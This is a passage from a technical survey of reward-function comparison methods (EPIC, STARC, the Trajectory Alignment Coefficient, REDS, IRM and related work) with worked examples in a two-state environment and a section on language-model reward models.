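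Regularisation, here a preference for small rewards, can therefore help in the reverse case, where only the algorithm's discount is wrong. If the algorithm assumes 0.49 and returns the smallest reward that fits, it adds potentials of about 1.18 and 0.78 to R_A, and the resulting reward orders policies exactly as R_A does. But regularisation can't help when the demonstrator's discount differs from the one people will use and the true reward is R_C. In that case, we need a reason to believe that rewards like R_C are unlikely.

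Prior knowledge can rule out some reward functions. If the reward is known to depend only on the state where the agent arrives, R_C is impossible, and in the two-state environment the algorithm recovers the correct ordering whatever discount it assumes. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward. In their framework, if the set contains the true reward with a probability of 95%, and the algorithm chooses from that set whenever it can, a robustness result for the set holds with a probability of at least 95%.

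The theorems do not estimate how often large errors occur in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models sometimes led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even though no realistic model will be perfect. Learning the model and the reward together from the same data does not easily solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations always allows degenerate solutions.

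### Low training error and high regret

A reward can also mislead an agent when no behavioural model is involved. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied rewards that are accurate on average over the data but lead to policies with high regret. They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high.

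The two-state environment shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a learned reward equals R_A except that it gives 3 instead of 0 for staying in state 0, and that this transition makes up 1% of the data. The average error is 0.03. An agent trained on this reward will always take a0, because staying in state 0 now earns 3 at every step. Its regret under R_A is the largest possible. If the transition made up 0.1% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.003, but the regret would stay the same.

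If each of the four transitions made up a quarter of the data, an average error of 0.03 would be safe. The errors on the four transitions could then add up to at most 0.12, too little to make a0 look better than a1 in either state. The largest safe error therefore depends on how well the data cover the rarest transition that matters.

The STARC distance between R_A and the learned reward is 0.89 no matter how rarely the transition appears in the data. But computing it requires the true reward on that transition, which the data barely contain.

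Developers of language models often limit such damage by penalising a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that similar mismatches between error and regret can occur even with this kind of penalty.

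## EPIC as a training objective, and the alternative of ranking trajectories

The studies discussed so far apply EPIC and STARC to rewards that already exist. Two robotics projects instead used EPIC during learning, adjusting a reward or the choice of a skill until the EPIC distance to a reference reward was small. Other work uses no reference reward and checks whether a reward ranks whole trajectories as a person does.

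### Choosing a skill by its reward

Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used EPIC to choose among behaviours that a robot had learned before it was given a task. During this early training, the policy takes as inputs the state and a vector z, the skill code, which selects the behaviour. A second network, the skill discriminator, learns to score how well a transition fits a given z, and that score is the reward for skill z. The training produces a family of intrinsic rewards R_int(s, s', z), one for each z, and a policy that has learned to maximise each of them.

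When a task arrives with its own reward R_task, the agent has to find the most suitable skill. The usual approach is to try skills out in the environment. Intrinsic Reward Matching (IRM) instead looks for

z* = the z that minimises D_EPIC(R_int(·, z), R_task)

If the two rewards are equivalent and the policy is near-optimal for its intrinsic reward, it is also near-optimal for the task. The search takes no steps in the environment, but a program must be able to evaluate the task reward on any pair of states.

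To estimate the distance, Adeniji and colleagues draw states and next states independently from a uniform distribution over the robot's approximate workspace, and use 1,024 samples for the averages in the canonical reward. Most of these pairs are jumps the robot cannot make in one step, so the discriminator has to score transitions unlike any it was trained on. The main search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples 1,000 skill codes, keeps the 100 with the smallest EPIC distance, samples new codes near those, and repeats this for five rounds. A second version minimizes the distance by gradient descent on the skill code z.

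The tests used simulated robot arms that reached for a target, pushed a block or operated kitchen fixtures. The table gives the reward each chosen skill earned before further training, averaged over three runs.

| How the skill was chosen | Reach | Push | Light switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, cross-entropy method | 95.9 | 80.2 | 182 |
| EPIC distance, gradient descent | 87.5 | 73.1 | 187 |
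| Real trials, cross-entropy method | 87.8 | 75.4 | 208 |
| Real trials, 10 random skills | 85.0 | 74.3 | 190 |
| Real trials, grid of 10 skills | 97.3 | 72.1 | 141 |
| Random skill, no selection | 16.7 | 51.5 | 53.7 |

Selecting skills with EPIC worked far better than selecting them at random, and about as well as selecting them by trial. The two versions of the cross-entropy method, one using EPIC and the other real trials, do the same amount of search, and neither is consistently better. A grid search with only ten trials did slightly better than both at reaching. EPIC mainly saves environment samples, since the cross-entropy method with real trials used up the whole budget intended for fine-tuning.

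For longer tasks, IRM chooses one skill for each stage and needs a separate reward for each stage. This multi-stage version also needs some environment samples, because it runs the skills chosen so far to collect states for the next comparison. Results were mixed: the cross-entropy version scored 58.4 on the hardest task, pushing a block around and into a tunnel, compared with 14.5 for real trials, but on an easier task with a barrier it scored 49.0, compared with 65.5 for real trials.

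An ablation replaced EPIC with simpler distances between the raw rewards. The score fell from 21.0 to 8.7 with L1 and 7.9 with L2. When the search also fitted a scale factor, the scores fell further, to 5.5 and 4.0, perhaps because a scale near zero makes all skills fit about equally well. The ablation shows that EPIC is a better objective than L1 or L2, but not which part of EPIC is responsible. It did not include a version with the Pearson distance and no canonicalisation, which would have isolated the effect of removing shaping.

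Another test suggests that the coverage distribution matters more than the one used for canonicalisation. Changing the canonicalisation distribution moved the score between 16.3 and 21.2, but restricting the coverage distribution to a small part of the workspace cut it to 5.9 or lower.

Sparse task rewards cause a related problem. On a square with sides of length 1, the EPIC distance gave almost no guidance when the task rewarded only states within 0.03 of the goal, but became useful when that radius was 0.07. A circle of radius 0.03 covers 0.28% of the square, so a uniform sample of 1,000 states contains about three rewarded states, compared with about 15 for a radius of 0.07.

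### Training a visual reward on subtask labels

IRM searches for a skill while the rewards stay fixed. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses EPIC to train the reward network itself. Its method, REDS, learns a reward from videos of a robot completing a task in stages, such as picking up a table leg, inserting it and screwing it in. A person or a program labels every frame with the number of the current stage, and REDS treats this number, ψ, as the true reward.

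The training loss has three parts:

- The EPIC distance between the learned reward and ψ, computed for every subtask.
- A penalty when the learned reward fails to rise by a set margin between an earlier and a later frame of an expert's video.
- A contrastive loss that matches each video segment with a text description of its subtask, so that the network can later recognise the stage without labels.

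The second part is necessary because ψ is constant within a stage and gives the robot no sign of progress there.

The learned reward depends only on the state the robot reaches, so canonicalisation only subtracts a constant, as it did for the CLIP reward. The exact EPIC loss is therefore a correlation loss, which trains the reward to rise and fall with the stage number but does not fix its scale. Kim and colleagues estimate the constant using eight extra samples for each state.

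They compared this loss with ordinary regression on the stage numbers in two simulated manipulation tasks, with eight runs each, and agents learned substantially less well with regression. Since canonicalisation does nothing here, the improvement must come from the correlation. This result is evidence for leaving the scale and offset free, but it doesn't test whether removing shaping helps.

The main experiments tested REDS on eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, and on a physical robot assembling furniture. On Meta-World, agents trained with REDS learned faster than those trained with the other learned rewards, and in some tasks did better than those trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. In the furniture task, the robot first learned from 300 demonstrations and then practised for 150 episodes. The average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45 with REDS,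 and to 1.25 with VIPER, which rewards behaviour to which a video prediction model assigns high probability.

Kim and colleagues also measured EPIC distances on demonstrations that they had not used in training.

| Task | Reference reward | Best baseline | REDS | Correlation for REDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | Hand-written | 0.565 | 0.491 | 0.52 |
| Push | Hand-written | 0.614 | 0.538 | 0.42 |
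| Peg Insert Side | Hand-written | 0.581 | 0.467 | 0.56 |
| Sweep Into | Hand-written | 0.625 | 0.467 | 0.56 |
| Furniture | Subtask labels | 0.600 | 0.071 | 0.99 |

The reference for the furniture result is the quantity that REDS was trained to match, which may be why that result looks by far the best. It shows that the network generalises to new videos, but it doesn't establish that the labels describe the task well. The Meta-World references are more independent, and the distances there are large. In Push, agents trained on REDS did better than those trained on the hand-written reward, although the two rewards were 0.538 apart, but in PointMaze a learned reward at a distance of 0.404 produced very bad policies. A distance from a hand-written reward is hard to interpret when that reward is only one way to teach the task.

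According to the paper, minimising the EPIC distance guarantees an upper limit on regret. The guarantee applies to regret under the subtask labels and depends on how well the data cover the behaviour of the optimal policies. Expert videos show almost only successful behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore train an agent on the first version of the reward, add its attempts to the data and retrain the reward. This improved results but required training a policy.

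### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

IRM and REDS both need a reference reward. Someone designing a reward for a new task usually has only an expert who can say which behaviour is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this situation. The expert compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, and TAC measures how far the two agree:

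TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the expert's and the reward's rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

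When there are no ties, TAC equals twice the share of correctly ranked pairs, minus 1. In that case it measures the same thing as accuracy on human comparisons, on a different scale, and is just as vulnerable to a change of distribution.

A reward function can also rank distributions over trajectories, such as policies, by expected return. In the two-state environment, R_A and its shaped version R_B rank the four policies identically, so TAC is 1. R_A and R_switch agree on two pairs and disagree on two, so TAC is 0.

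Muslimani and colleagues prove that positive scaling and adding a constant leave TAC unchanged when trajectories never end. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged, whatever the potential, if and only if the two items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states, because shaping then changes both returns by the same amount.

In the two-state environment, shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories that start in different states. A trajectory that starts in state 0 and switches at every step has a return of 4/3 under both R_A and R_B. One that starts in state 1 and stays there has a return of 2 under R_A but 0 under R_B. Episode return correlation has the same weakness.

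Short clips violate the other condition, because after n steps shaping also leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return, where sₙ is the last state. With a discount of γ = 0.99, γⁿ is still about 0.13 after 200 steps. Adding a constant to the reward can also change the ranking if episodes differ in length.

### Two studies with practitioners

The 2025 paper tested TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, in a small grid where an agent must find food and water. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The researchers then checked which reward trained better agents. Every participant worked under three conditions:

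| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with TAC, but this difference was not significant, and the times exclude what an expert would need to produce the ranking. The researchers computed the ranking from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking a human expert. They also used this score to judge the trained agents. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use TAC when the ranking is accurate, but it doesn't test TAC with inconsistent human judgements.

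In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) chose TAC over EPIC, DARD and STARC because those three need a ground-truth reward. They then ran a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand. Five participants saw the return of every clip under their current weights, and the other six also saw the TAC.

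Agents trained on the TAC group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group (one-sided test, p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Participants still adjusted their weights many times, on average 44 with TAC and 50 without it.

### Learning rewards from rankings

The same 2026 paper turned TAC into a training loss. TAC counts pairs, so it changes in jumps, and gradient methods cannot follow it. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth average over pairs:

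E[y · tanh(α(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)))]

Here y is 1 if the person prefers ξ₁ and −1 if they prefer ξ₂. As α grows, tanh approaches 1 or −1, and for strict preferences the average approaches TAC.

Soft-TAC reduces the influence of pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong, whereas under the usual cross-entropy loss they continue to affect the reward strongly. This prevents a few mistaken or unlearnable preferences from outweighing the rest, but it may also give too little weight to pairs that are correct and important.

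Results on the simpler tasks were modest. In Lunar Lander, agents succeeded 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. Agents trained on the environment's own reward succeeded 100% of the time. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, the two losses gave nearly equal scores of 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 from the environment's own reward.

Soft-TAC had its clearest advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where Muslimani and colleagues used comparisons of lap times to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, because the gradients from misranked pairs cancelled those from the other pairs, while training with Soft-TAC gave 7.0. Drivers trained on the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward.

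*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that learns a reward function from trajectories rated, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". R4 takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a differentiable approximation of the ranks to make training possible.

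In both tasks that used ratings from eight people, agents trained on R4's rewards learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained with an earlier rating-based method. In experiments with simulated ratings, Kharyal and colleagues also computed TAC between the learned rewards and the environment's reward, and found that R4's rewards were generally better aligned than those of other methods.

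Both papers prove that, with noise-free labels and idealised versions of their losses, the best solutions are exactly the rewards that order the labelled trajectories correctly. This result covers only the training data. Many rewards can order those trajectories correctly, and they may disagree about everything else.

### TAC where training a policy costs too much

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used TAC as its main test, although the true rewards were available. Its method, EARS, is for tasks where running the environment is slow or dangerous. A language model proposes a small set of measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. EARS then constructs trajectories by choosing values for these features, collects preferences between them from a person or a language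 model, and fits a weight to each feature.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give several reasons for using TAC rather than scoring trained policies. Training in their environments takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal policy is infeasible. A trained policy also shows only what a reward ranks highest, whereas TAC tests the whole ranking. Finally, they wanted a reward that matches the intended goal, and how easily an agent learns from that reward is a separate question.

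The evaluation of EARS used rankings of 500 real trajectories with a common starting state. For an insulin-dosing reward that puts health first, EARS reached a TAC of 0.85 when a language model labelled the preferences from a realistic written description of the goal. Prompting the language model to write a reward function directly from the same description gave 0.27. EARS did worse than this direct prompting on one of the two traffic-control rewards.

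A TAC of 0.85 without ties means the reward still misranks 7.5% of pairs. With 500 trajectories, that is about 9,400 of 124,750 pairs, and the score is the same whether they involve the best trajectories or mediocre ones. All 500 trajectories also came from agents being trained on the true reward, so an agent trained on the learned reward might find behaviour that none of them contains. The experiments with simulated preferences have a further weakness, because the researchers used the true ranking of the same 500 test trajectories to fit the function that labelled the imagined trajectories.

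### What each test needs and can miss

| Test | What it needs | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Both rewards on arbitrary transitions, and a coverage distribution | One on transitions with little coverage |
| STARC | Both rewards, and samples of next states from the environment | One that matters only under different dynamics |
| TAC | A ranking of some trajectories, and the reward's return on each | One on unranked behaviour, or in the size of a gain or loss |
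| Rollout method | A trained policy, and the true reward or a judge | One on behaviour that the policy avoids |

TAC requires the least input from the person who knows the goal. In their grid, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200, though a larger task may well need more than 12. TAC also never evaluates impossible transitions, because recorded trajectories contain none. The reward that gives 100 for (0, a0, 1) therefore has a TAC of 1 with R_A, although the EPIC distance between them is large.

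However, TAC ignores the size of each preference. In an example from the 2025 paper, a reward function gives a car a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order, so TAC is 1. But a policy with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though most people would not. The return for a crash would have to be below −90 to reverse this. Adding the risky policy to the ranking exposes the error and lowers TAC to 0.67, but only if someone thinks to include it and the expert can judge a gamble.

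EPIC and STARC can detect this kind of error without such a gamble, because they use the numerical rewards. But they need a reference reward with the right numbers, and a person who can only rank outcomes cannot supply one.

### Reward models that score a whole response

A reward model for a language model usually gives one score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. This is a decision process with a single step. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends. If the end state has a potential of zero, as is usual, shaping adds

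γ·0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x)

Shaping therefore shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. It can't change which response is better.

Training on human comparisons leaves this shift undetermined. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, in which Φ(x) cancels. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still give the same response very different scores. The following example has two prompts with two responses each.

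| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first response | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Prompt A, second response | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Prompt B, first response | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt B, second response | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Models 1 and 2 score the same response highest on each prompt, but the Pearson distance between their raw scores is 0.67, close to that of unrelated rewards. Models 2 and 3 score different responses highest on both prompts, but their distance is only 0.10 because both give much higher scores to prompt A's responses than to prompt B's. Subtracting each prompt's average score corrects the first distance to 0 and the second to 1.

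Value-Adjusted Levelling makes this same correction in a one-step process, where the value of a prompt is the average score of a fixed policy's responses. The correction needs several responses per prompt, but it doesn't need a value network and so avoids the errors that made STARC estimates unreliable for the robot arm. If both reward models score the same responses, any shift that depends only on the prompt cancels exactly, however few responses there are. TAC needs no correction if it compares only responses to the same prompt.

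If training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt still has no effect, but scaling the scores up makes the penalty relatively weaker. Training on the original and rescaled scores with the same penalty can therefore produce different language models, even though EPIC and STARC put the two sets of scores at distance zero.
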